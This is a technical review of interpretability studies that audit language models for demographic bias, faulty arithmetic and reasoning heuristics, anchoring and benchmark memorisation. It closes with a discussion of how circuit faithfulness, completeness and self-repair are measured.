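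Patching a single layer worked less well for race than for gender, although an early layer and several middle layers all had an effect. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. Ahsan and colleagues concluded that information about race is more spread out than information about gender.

They also used patching to assign a gender or race to patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. On average, the rate of "yes" answers was 3.5 points higher for women than for men and 8.3 points higher for Black patients than for white ones. The racial gap varied widely with the wording of the question. When the researchers instead stated the patient's race in the prompt, the gap was 4.3 points, so an auditor should not treat the patched result as a precise estimate of the model's bias under ordinary prompts.

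In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether removing a stereotype also removes useful knowledge. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names with genders and races, which requires real knowledge, and to match professions with them, which reveals stereotypes. They measured bias by the equal-outcomes standard, as the distance from an even split between groups. They then ablated the 100 features in each layer that most affected the model's answers about names. This reduced gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved the model's recognition of gender from names. It reduced racial bias by 34.2%, but accuracy at recognising race fell by 2.1%.

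The method of choosing features greatly affected the results. Ablating only features that both affected the answer and correlated with the group labels could raise racial bias by more than 95%. Education required a different method from race and gender. When the model guessed the education each job requires, ablating the features with the largest effects increased bias by 75.5%, because the model answered "Bachelor's degree" too often. Ablating features that correlated with education levels reduced it by about 31%.

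Many of the features with large effects responded to formal or technical language rather than to words about race or gender. An auditor who chose features by their descriptions would probably not have ablated them. This may help explain why ablating clearly labelled race features had so little effect in Ahsan and Wallace's study.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that neurons linked to race also responded to many other clues. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some neurons promoted explicit group names, while others promoted countries, languages or surnames. The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect clues, such as needing an interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B misclassified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian.

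Hu and colleagues reversed the neurons linked to the wrong answer so that they pushed strongly against it. In Llama, reversing the neurons for explicit group names corrected about 80% of the wrong answers. Reversing those for countries and languages worked less well, although they had been more active, so activity was a poor guide to a neuron's effect. Because the neurons were in the last four layers, reversing them may only have stopped the model from saying "Asian", without improving its understanding of the notes. Testing the intervention on notes about Asian patients would show whether it harms correct answers.

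### Edits that fail when the prompt changes

The edit that Nguyen and Tan applied to Gemma 2B covered many directions, known together as a subspace. They trained it to carry the effect of an applicant's name. If they took the part of one applicant's activation that lay inside the subspace and swapped it into another's, the decision should change as if they had swapped the names:

*new activation = part of A's activation outside the subspace + part of B's activation inside it*

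The researchers used a subspace of 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last token of the prompt, in whichever layer worked best. For university admissions, swapping the part inside this subspace gave the same decision as changing the name in 85% of tests. They then replaced that part with its average over applicants of all races, so that it no longer distinguished between races.

The intervention reduced bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, where bias is the spread of decisions across white, Black, Asian and Latino names attached to the same qualifications. Instructions were unreliable by comparison. The model's hiring bias more than doubled when it was asked not to discriminate, and several other instructions made it reject everyone.

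Editing a subspace trained on admissions also reduced bias in hiring by 63%. But when the admissions applications were bulleted lists, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated race explicitly, the edit greatly reduced bias, but no more than replacing the entire activation at that point with an average. The subspace was therefore partly specific to the original prompts.

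Partly because of this result, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés. The directions transferred well. A likely reason is that they only subtracted averages, which leaves much less room to fit details of a particular prompt than training a 500-dimensional subspace does.

### Why the edits had such different effects

Karvonen and Marks edited a direction that includes everything that differs on average between two groups, even if the difference is spread over hundreds of features or lies in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. Ahsan and Wallace ablated only a few features, whose descriptions mentioned race or ethnicity.

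In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and found no bias in its decisions. However, the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew through most of the layers. Adding 5 to 40 times this difference to the activations in middle layers could reverse almost all decisions of some kinds. A name would normally cause a much smaller change, so the result doesn't show that the difference affects decisions in ordinary use. The researchers also couldn't trace the difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders.

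Editing more directions does not always remove more bias. Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions, but 42% to 62% of the bias remained. They edited only one layer and one position, so attention heads in later layers could retrieve information about race again from the applicant's name. Editing every layer and position, as Karvonen and Marks did, makes this much harder. Ahsan and colleagues found that several layers together affect race more than any single layer does, which also favours editing several layers. But editing more layers is not enough if the edit misses most of the relevant information in each one, which would explain why ablating features in five layers didn't help with clinical notes.

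Ahsan and Wallace suggest another explanation for the remaining gap, which is that models mix race with clinical facts. Their race feature was also active on several medical conditions. But the two copies of each note differed only in the word for the patient's race, so this explanation requires that word to have changed how the model processed the clinical facts, for instance by making a feature for high blood pressure more active. Ablating race features in a middle layer would not undo a change made in earlier layers. An auditor could test for such a change by comparing the activity of clinical features between the two copies.

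The best-supported explanation is that information about race is spread over many features, layers and positions, and that the hiring edit worked because it covered more of them. It is also plausible, but less well tested, that information about race is mixed with clinical facts. The studies used different models, cues and measures of bias, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. Applying the hiring edit to the clinical notes, first in one layer and then in every layer, would be a more direct test. If the bias remained after editing every layer, mixing with clinical facts would be the more likely explanation.

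## Finding faulty heuristics in arithmetic and reasoning

An auditor who finds that an applicant's name affects a model's hiring decisions has found a fault, because the name should be irrelevant. Faults in arithmetic are harder to identify because every number in a problem is relevant, so the auditor has to find out how the model combines them. The model might follow a reliable procedure such as column subtraction, recall the answer from its training data, or apply rough rules that usually give the right answer. Tests on easy problems can't distinguish between these methods.

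### Subtraction with rough rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the model must answer immediately with a single token. To locate the circuit, they inserted each component's activations from an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much this shifted the probabilities of the two answers.

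In Llama 3 8B, the computation has three main parts:

1. The first MLP layer adds information about each number. One neuron is active for numbers above 100, for example, and another for numbers ending in 8.
2. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20.
3. Neurons in the second half of the model respond to patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit.

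This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 and needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers. The researchers labelled a neuron with a rule if at least 60% of the sums that activated it most fitted that rule. They could label 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Some neurons respond to a range, such as results between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, such as an even first number, or to a digit pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.

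A simplified example shows how such rules can produce 158 for 226 − 68. Suppose that there are four rules, and that each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 156 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

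Each rule alone allows wrong answers, but only 158 fits all four. If the neuron for the tens digit fails to respond to this sum, 158 and 168 tie at three points, and a small boost to 168 from another neuron could make the model give that answer.

When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, according to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). About 80% had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that only estimated the size of the result would more often be off by 1 or 2.

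To check that the neurons work as labelled, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on sums that didn't fit. The model can still get a sum right without one rule because several others still favour the right answer. Accuracy dropped much further when the researchers ablated neurons from many of the rules that applied to a sum than when they ablated the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

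The rules explain the model's right answers better than its wrong ones. The researchers compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the wrong ones, but the difference is too small to predict which sums the model will get wrong. The labels are also loose, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest examples may not fit its rule. Llama 3 treats every number below 1,000 as one token, and a model that splits numbers into digits might use a different method.

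### The same sums in symbols, words and code

Llama 3 8B's accuracy on an arithmetic problem depends on how the problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave the model 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It got 96.9% right as Python code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

To test whether each format uses its own neurons, the researchers ranked the later-layer neurons in this model and two smaller Llama models by their effect in each format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Ablating these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. In Llama 3 8B, the shared neurons alone could perform nearly all of those layers' function in addition and subtraction.

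Next, the researchers took calculations that the model got right when they were written as code or word problems but wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors, whereas copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

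Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, and that most failures come from the activations within it. But these neurons raise the scores of particular answers, so the repair, which copies their activations from a run that produced 158, may simply insert "158". That would correct the output even if the error arose earlier, for example because attention heads failed to carry the right numbers to the last position. The researchers did not study those heads. The neurons' roles also varied with the format, and only 30.6% matched exactly the same types of rule in all three. An auditor who has explained a model's errors on symbolic problems should therefore test the explanation again on word problems.

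### Bible verses and decimals

In 2024, language models often made mistakes when comparing decimals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8. That October, Transluce, an independent research lab, released a tool that shows which neurons contributed to an answer and what they respond to. The tool uses descriptions of every neuron in the Llama model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues generated with a specially trained language model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). On automated measures, these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

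Transluce's researchers found that neurons for Bible verses and for the September 11 attacks contributed to the error. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and Americans write September 11 as 9/11. Switching off the verse neurons raised accuracy on such comparisons by 21 percentage points.

They ran no detailed controls, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons mattered. The intervention might also have made the model less likely to choose the decimal with more digits, which would fix 9.8 against 9.11 but cause errors on 9.8 against 9.91. Another control is to swap the order of the numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested comparisons between numbers in different notations and found that two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B,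 almost always chose the second number. The best model with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 70% right, while GPT-4.1 got over 92%.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar error to how models split numbers into tokens. The decimal 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model compares 11 with 9. This is compatible with Transluce's explanation, because the tokens make it easy to treat 11 as a whole number, and texts with verses and dates contain many cases where that is correct. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) also found signs that six models mix a number's value with its resemblance to other strings of digits. An auditor could separate the two explanations by telling the model that the numbers are lengths in metres. This leaves the numbers' tokens unchanged but makes verses less relevant, so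 an improvement would suggest that context matters.

A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce a letter from the founders* reported a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. When the reader suppressed neurons linked to Indian cities and currency (rupees are abbreviated "Rs"), the model correctly answered two. But a user who tries many groups of neurons on one question may find one that corrects the answer by chance. Suppressing the same neurons would also have to help with other words to show that they caused the error.

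### Syllogisms with unbelievable premises

Logic offers a cleaner test because the subject matter shouldn't affect the answer. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". It measures the logit difference between C, the right answer, and B.

Some attention heads in the first half of the model repeat the first premise and so favour B. Another head, 11.10, responds to the second appearance of B and lowers its score. Later heads then copy C to the end of the prompt. The model reaches C by correcting an initial tendency to output B. Ablating this circuit reduced the logit difference, but ablating all the other heads left the model's performance intact.

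Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit remained necessary in every case. By itself, it recovered much of the model's performance on true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", but not on false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". The researchers infer that heads outside the circuit bring in beliefs about the world.

They also changed the subject of the syllogism, such as "men", which is irrelevant to the choice between "humans" and "mortal". With real words, this reduced the logit difference by an average of 0.66, about three times the original difference. With letters, the average reduction was 0.00. However, the effects varied widely (±1.27 for words and ±0.64 for letters), so changing the letter may still have mattered in individual cases.

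These experiments show that words disturb the circuit, but not that believability is the reason. Results from other models suggest that something else is involved too:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Llama and Qwen were less accurate on false premises, as expected from belief bias. Pythia was more accurate on them, and it lost most of its accuracy when words replaced letters. How often words appear together in ordinary text could explain some of these results. The researchers did not isolate and ablate the heads responsible for the beliefs, which would directly test whether those heads cause the errors.

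### The pull of an irrelevant number

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the circuit that causes anchoring in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. They added a sentence about a slot machine before each question, with a low or high number in it as the anchor. The control version replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. All four models' estimates shifted towards the anchor. The effect was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen, whose average estimate moved by 14% of the range of options for low anchors and 20% for high ones. For a question with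 options from 15 to 49 days, a 20% shift is about seven days. The shifts were only about 4% in the base version of Llama.

To find the circuit, they estimated how much each component or connection affected the logit difference between the correct option and the anchor. They then kept a circuit's activations from the control prompt and replaced all others with those from the anchored prompt. Circuits made of connections were much more faithful than circuits made of whole components, with scores averaged across circuit sizes of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.71. The same head or layer probably also contributes usefully through other connections, and ablating it completely would remove those contributions too.

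The circuits for low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their connections, and each worked almost as well for the other kind of anchor. They transferred less reliably between versions of a model. In the base Qwen, its own top 5% of connections had a faithfulness of 0.917 for low anchors, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version reached only 0.291. An auditor therefore has to repeat the search after further training, as with the bias circuits in GPT-2 and Llama 2.

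Owusu and colleagues did not test a repair, and it remains unclear what the connections compute. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so part of the circuit may simply match a number in the prompt to the same number in the list. Leaving the anchor out of the options would test this. For high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, the logit difference had a correlation of only 0.18 with the shift in the estimate, so a circuit that explains the logit difference may explain little of the shift.

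### Irrelevant details in physics problems

An irrelevant detail can also make a model less confident in a correct answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a kinetic energy problem that mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to this answer was almost two-thirds lower at 80 square metres than at 10.

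The researchers built 155 groups of four problems, using algebra software to check that the changed detail could not affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a group if the probability of the correct answer fell by at least 39% from the first version to any of the others. Qwen was sensitive to half of the 140 groups in the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 22.9%. The largest effects came from numbers close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 newton-metres, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 cut the probability by a factor of more than 20,000.

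In 15 of the groups, the four versions state the same quantity in different units, such as 200 watts and 0.2 kilowatts, so a drop in confidence could reflect difficulty converting units rather than a response to irrelevant information. Only five of these groups were in the main test, and without them Qwen's rate would still be 48%.

Mishra and colleagues then ablated four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen and tested the model on 20 groups to which it was strongly sensitive. They divided the reduction in each drop by the drop's original size, so a score of 1 means the drop disappeared. The average score was 1.87, which means the intervention overcorrected and left the model more confident with the misleading number than with the original one. Capping each group's score at 1 lowers the average to 0.97. One head accounted for almost all of the effect.

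The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Random changes of the same size had an average effect of 0.02, and accuracy on 40 other groups rose from 70.0% to 71.3%. But the same ablation elsewhere in the model had an effect of 0.37, and inserting activations from a problem with a harmless distractor had an effect of 0.59. Some of the improvement is therefore not specific to this head or to the misleading number.

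The researchers have not explained what the head does or why removing it reverses the drop. The ablation had little effect on four of the five unit-conversion groups tested. Similar ablations in Llama and a larger DeepSeek model had no reliable effect, so those models may respond to irrelevant details through other components.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

With some heuristics, a model recalls a stored answer instead of solving the problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when a program confirms its final answer. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math improved greatly on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, suspected that the model had seen the test questions during its original training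 and that the rewards made it more likely to recall the answers.

The researchers first gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only part of each question, to see whether it could complete the question and answer it from memory. The model showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, but Llama and OLMo models did not. Comparisons between activations then suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20. When the researchers restored the original MLP weights there, accuracy on apparently memorised questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

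Their selective intervention works in three steps:

1. A probe in layer 19 scores each question for signs of recall.
2. If the score is higher than for 99% of control questions, the researchers halve the activations of the 50 neurons in that layer most closely linked to recall. Otherwise they leave the model alone.
3. They check whether a previously correct answer is now wrong. If so, they conclude that it depended on the shortcut.

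The MATH-500 questions in this test were the 128 that the model had answered wrongly before the training and correctly afterwards:

| Test | Questions that triggered the intervention | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (128 questions) | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME-2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
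| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The intervention removed 19 successes on MATH-500 and one on the newer tests. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some MATH-500 answers, but much of the difference comes from the experiment's design. The probe never triggered the intervention on three of the newer tests, so accuracy on them could not change. The probe might also respond to the style of MATH-500 questions rather than to recall. Restoring the layers gives better evidence, because the researchers also did this on LiveMathBench and saw no loss.

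The choice of questions could also explain some of the 19 losses. The model answered all 128 correctly before the intervention, so the score could only fall. The model had also recently got these questions wrong, and many may have been at the limit of its ability, where any disturbance can change the answer. Halving 50 random neurons on the same 79 questions would show how many successes would disappear anyway.

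Some of the original gains may not have come from memory. Yan and colleagues think the small improvement on LiveMathBench came from better-formatted answers and from drawing out abilities the model already had, and the same could have happened on MATH-500. The 60 answers that stayed correct after the intervention are ambiguous too, since the model may have solved those problems or recalled the answers by another route. An auditor could test for memorisation from outside the model by changing the numbers in a MATH-500 question. A memorised answer would then be wrong, while a model that can solve the problem should still get it right.

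Given all the evidence, memorisation probably caused part of the gain on MATH-500, but the figure of 19 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### When a heuristic is a fault

Simple rules can combine into an exact method. If one group of neurons always identified the right range of ten numbers, such as 150 to 159, and another always identified the last digit, the model would never get a subtraction wrong. Llama 3 makes arithmetic mistakes because its rules sometimes fail to respond, or raise the correct answer's score too little. Removing these rules would not reveal a better method. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, even early in training. Nikankin and colleagues therefore suggest that better arithmetic may require changing the model's training or design.

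By contrast, switching off the verse neurons improved comparisons. But the rule that 11 comes after 8 is correct for Bible verses and for software, where version 9.11 is newer than 9.8. The model's mistake is applying the rule to decimals. An auditor who considers switching off these neurons should also check whether the model can still put verses and software versions in order.

The syllogism circuit gives the right answer for "All A are B. All B are C", but it may do so just by avoiding the term that appears twice. The prompt "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" would test this, because the premises support only B, the repeated term, and a model that avoids repeated terms would wrongly say C. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms of syllogism, and the model reached 60% accuracy on only four of them, so it had no general method for logic.

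Anchoring is harder to classify. In ordinary writing, a number just before a question is usually relevant, so a model that takes it into account will often do better. Anchoring becomes a fault when the number is clearly irrelevant, as in a sentence about a slot machine. The harm also depends on how people use the model. Qwen's falling confidence in 36 joules does no harm if they read only the final answer, but if they use confidence to decide which answers to check, mentioning a laboratory's floor area could lead them to review a correct answer.

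## Measuring how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for

After finding a circuit, an auditor needs to measure how much of the model's behaviour it explains. Researchers look for three properties. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the behaviour after the auditor ablates everything outside it. It is *complete* if it includes every part that contributes, even parts that work against the behaviour. It is *minimal* if removing any part would change the result. The whole model is always faithful and complete, so a circuit is only informative if it is also small.

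### A worked example

The usual formula for faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model and with a model in which the auditor has ablated every component:

*faithfulness = (circuit alone − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)*

Faithfulness is calculated from scores such as the logit difference. Suppose a model prefers "she" to "he" after "The nurse said that", with a logit difference of 3.0. When the auditor ablates every component, a difference of 0.5 remains, which doesn't depend on the word "nurse". When the auditor ablates only the components outside the circuit, the difference is 2.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8.

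The auditor then ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. The logit difference is now 1.5, and the same formula gives 0.4. It would be 0 if only the circuit could produce the preference, so the rest of the model must be able to produce some of it too. The two results add up to 1.2, so they are not shares of a total, because some of the preference can come from either part of the model. If the auditor removed the circuit as a repair, the probability of "she" relative to "he" would fall from 95% to only 82%.

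Wang and colleagues found the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they used a stricter test of its completeness. They made the same further ablation in the circuit and in the full model, then compared the results. If removing one head lowers the full model's performance by 0.3 logits but the circuit's by 0.8, the full model compensates for the loss in some way that the circuit doesn't. Hanna and colleagues note that this test takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear which ablations to try. Checking how much a circuit overlaps with one found by hand is easier, but the circuit found by hand may itself be incomplete.

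### How the method changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the auditor measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that small changes in method can alter the score considerably. They identified six choices that researchers make when testing a circuit, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace an activation with, and which token positions to intervene on. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

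An auditor can either ablate everything outside the circuit or restore the circuit's activations in a run on altered input. Some of the effect of restored activations can travel through connections outside the circuit. The 57% and 69% recovered in the actor-name experiment came from restoring activations, so they are not directly comparable with scores from ablating the rest of the model.

Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages at specific token positions. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the median recovery well above 100%. Recovery fell when the researchers used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated every token position. It was higher for sentences that mentioned the repeated name first ("When John and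 Mary went to the store, John…") than for those that mentioned the other name first.

The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where scores varied widely and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

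### Choosing what to replace activations with

Zero ablation deletes everything a component contributes, while mean ablation and resampling (using an activation from another prompt) delete only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with an existing tiny model built to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

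Three automatic methods found this model's true circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling, which the methods also relied on. Earlier researchers had concluded that the methods failed to find the circuit fully, but they had defined it by zero ablation.

An auditor who wants to know how a name affects hiring should replace the activations outside the circuit with activations from the same résumé with a different name. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the components that make the model answer "Yes" or "No" at all.

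The choice of baseline can also make a circuit look better than it is. In their gender-bias task, Hanna and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" and counted the model's score on the altered prompt as zero faithfulness. With the GPT-2 probabilities that Vig and colleagues reported, the logit difference in favour of "she" is about 2.0 for "nurse" and −2.6 for "man". A circuit that showed no preference between the pronouns would therefore have a faithfulness of 2.6 / 4.6, or 0.57. An auditor should report the raw scores alongside the ratio so readers can see whether the circuit alone is biased.

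### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) responds to these problems with a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits. It covers four tasks and several models, and pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt so that everyone makes the same replacements.

The benchmark also divides faithfulness into two measures, because researchers had used the word for different goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help the model do a task, while others wanted to find every part with a strong effect, including those that hinder it. Both measures use the circuit's faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit–model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A faithfulness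 of 1.3 improves the performance ratio but counts as an error of 0.3 in the distance. The distance suits a bias audit better, since an auditor also needs to find the components that hold the bias back. Both measures also reflect minimality, because a method scores well only if its small circuits are already faithful.

Random circuits had distances of 0.68 to 0.75. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, had distances of 0.00 to 0.22 and was the best method overall. It did worst on the harder of two sets of school science questions.

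A fixed procedure makes scores comparable, but they still depend on the procedure. On GPT-2, circuits found by the basic version of attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 when it used counterfactual prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with counterfactual prompts to do better, because the benchmark also tested them with counterfactual prompts.

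Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked its connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The method with the best distances overall scored only 0.71. Patching each connection exactly scored 0.28, although it had done very well on GPT-2. The researchers suggest this low score may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, or because testing connections one at a time does not predict the effect of ablating many together.

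### Scores from 0.07 to 3.48

Faithfulness can be negative or greater than 1, even though it looks like a percentage. The addition circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.17 on a task about objects in boxes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reported an even wider range of scores.

They studied sentences that a reader can interpret in two ways. After "The guitarist knew the song", the sentence could end, or it could continue with "was too long". After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. The researchers found the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the model's choice and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits:

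| Model | Type of sentence | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

Hanna and Mueller think the circuit scored 3.48 because it left out many features that favour the other interpretation. The score doesn't mean that the circuit explains 348% of the behaviour. Suppose some features push towards one reading by 5.0 logits and others push against it by 4.0, for a net push of 1.0. A circuit that includes 4.5 of the 5.0 but only 1.0 of the 4.0 would score 3.5. A circuit can also have a faithfulness close to 1 because it omits equal amounts on both sides.

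As the researchers added features, the scores moved slowly towards 1, though sometimes away from it. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand. The test also inflated the scores by leaving all features in the earliest layers in place, whether or not they belonged to the circuit.

The features still affected the model's choice. Switching on Pythia's features for grammatical subjects and switching off those for objects, or doing the opposite, reversed the model's preferred reading. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type. Features with a score far from 1 can therefore affect the model's behaviour without being the whole mechanism.

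### Self-repair

When an auditor ablates one component, others may change their output and compensate for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. A small effect from ablation therefore does not prove that a component is unimportant.

Wang and colleagues found an early example of compensation after ablation, in which backup heads copy "Mary" when the main heads are missing. In 2023, another group called a similar response the "Hydra effect". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads contribute. Ablating the three main heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the main heads and held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the main and backup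 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues used this to search for backups. They measured the effect of ablating each head twice, in the normal model and after removing the main heads:

*backup score = effect with the main heads removed − effect with the main heads present*

A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is. This score identified the known backup heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the normal model reached 0.67.

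The researchers also tested completeness by removing the main heads from both the full model and an incomplete circuit, then comparing how much the logit difference fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads with the highest backup scores to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms, where the ranking of heads agreed only slightly with how much repair each one provided. The auditor also has to know the main heads before searching.

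### Backups that were already active

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating, or "backup", components are already active in the normal model rather than idle until another component fails. They push against the component that the auditor removes. Removing it weakens their opposition, which looks like a repair.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons and measured how the contributions of later components changed:

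*contribution = constant + γ · λ*

Here *λ* is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. If *γ* is negative, the component contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a *γ* reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to the results at three values of *λ* predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A component that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some level would not follow a straight line.

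The researchers chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 81 is not an estimate for the whole model. In an earlier study, Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. But Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the backup heads were already partly active, since they contributed 0.57 logits and responded more strongly as the researchers removed more of the main heads.

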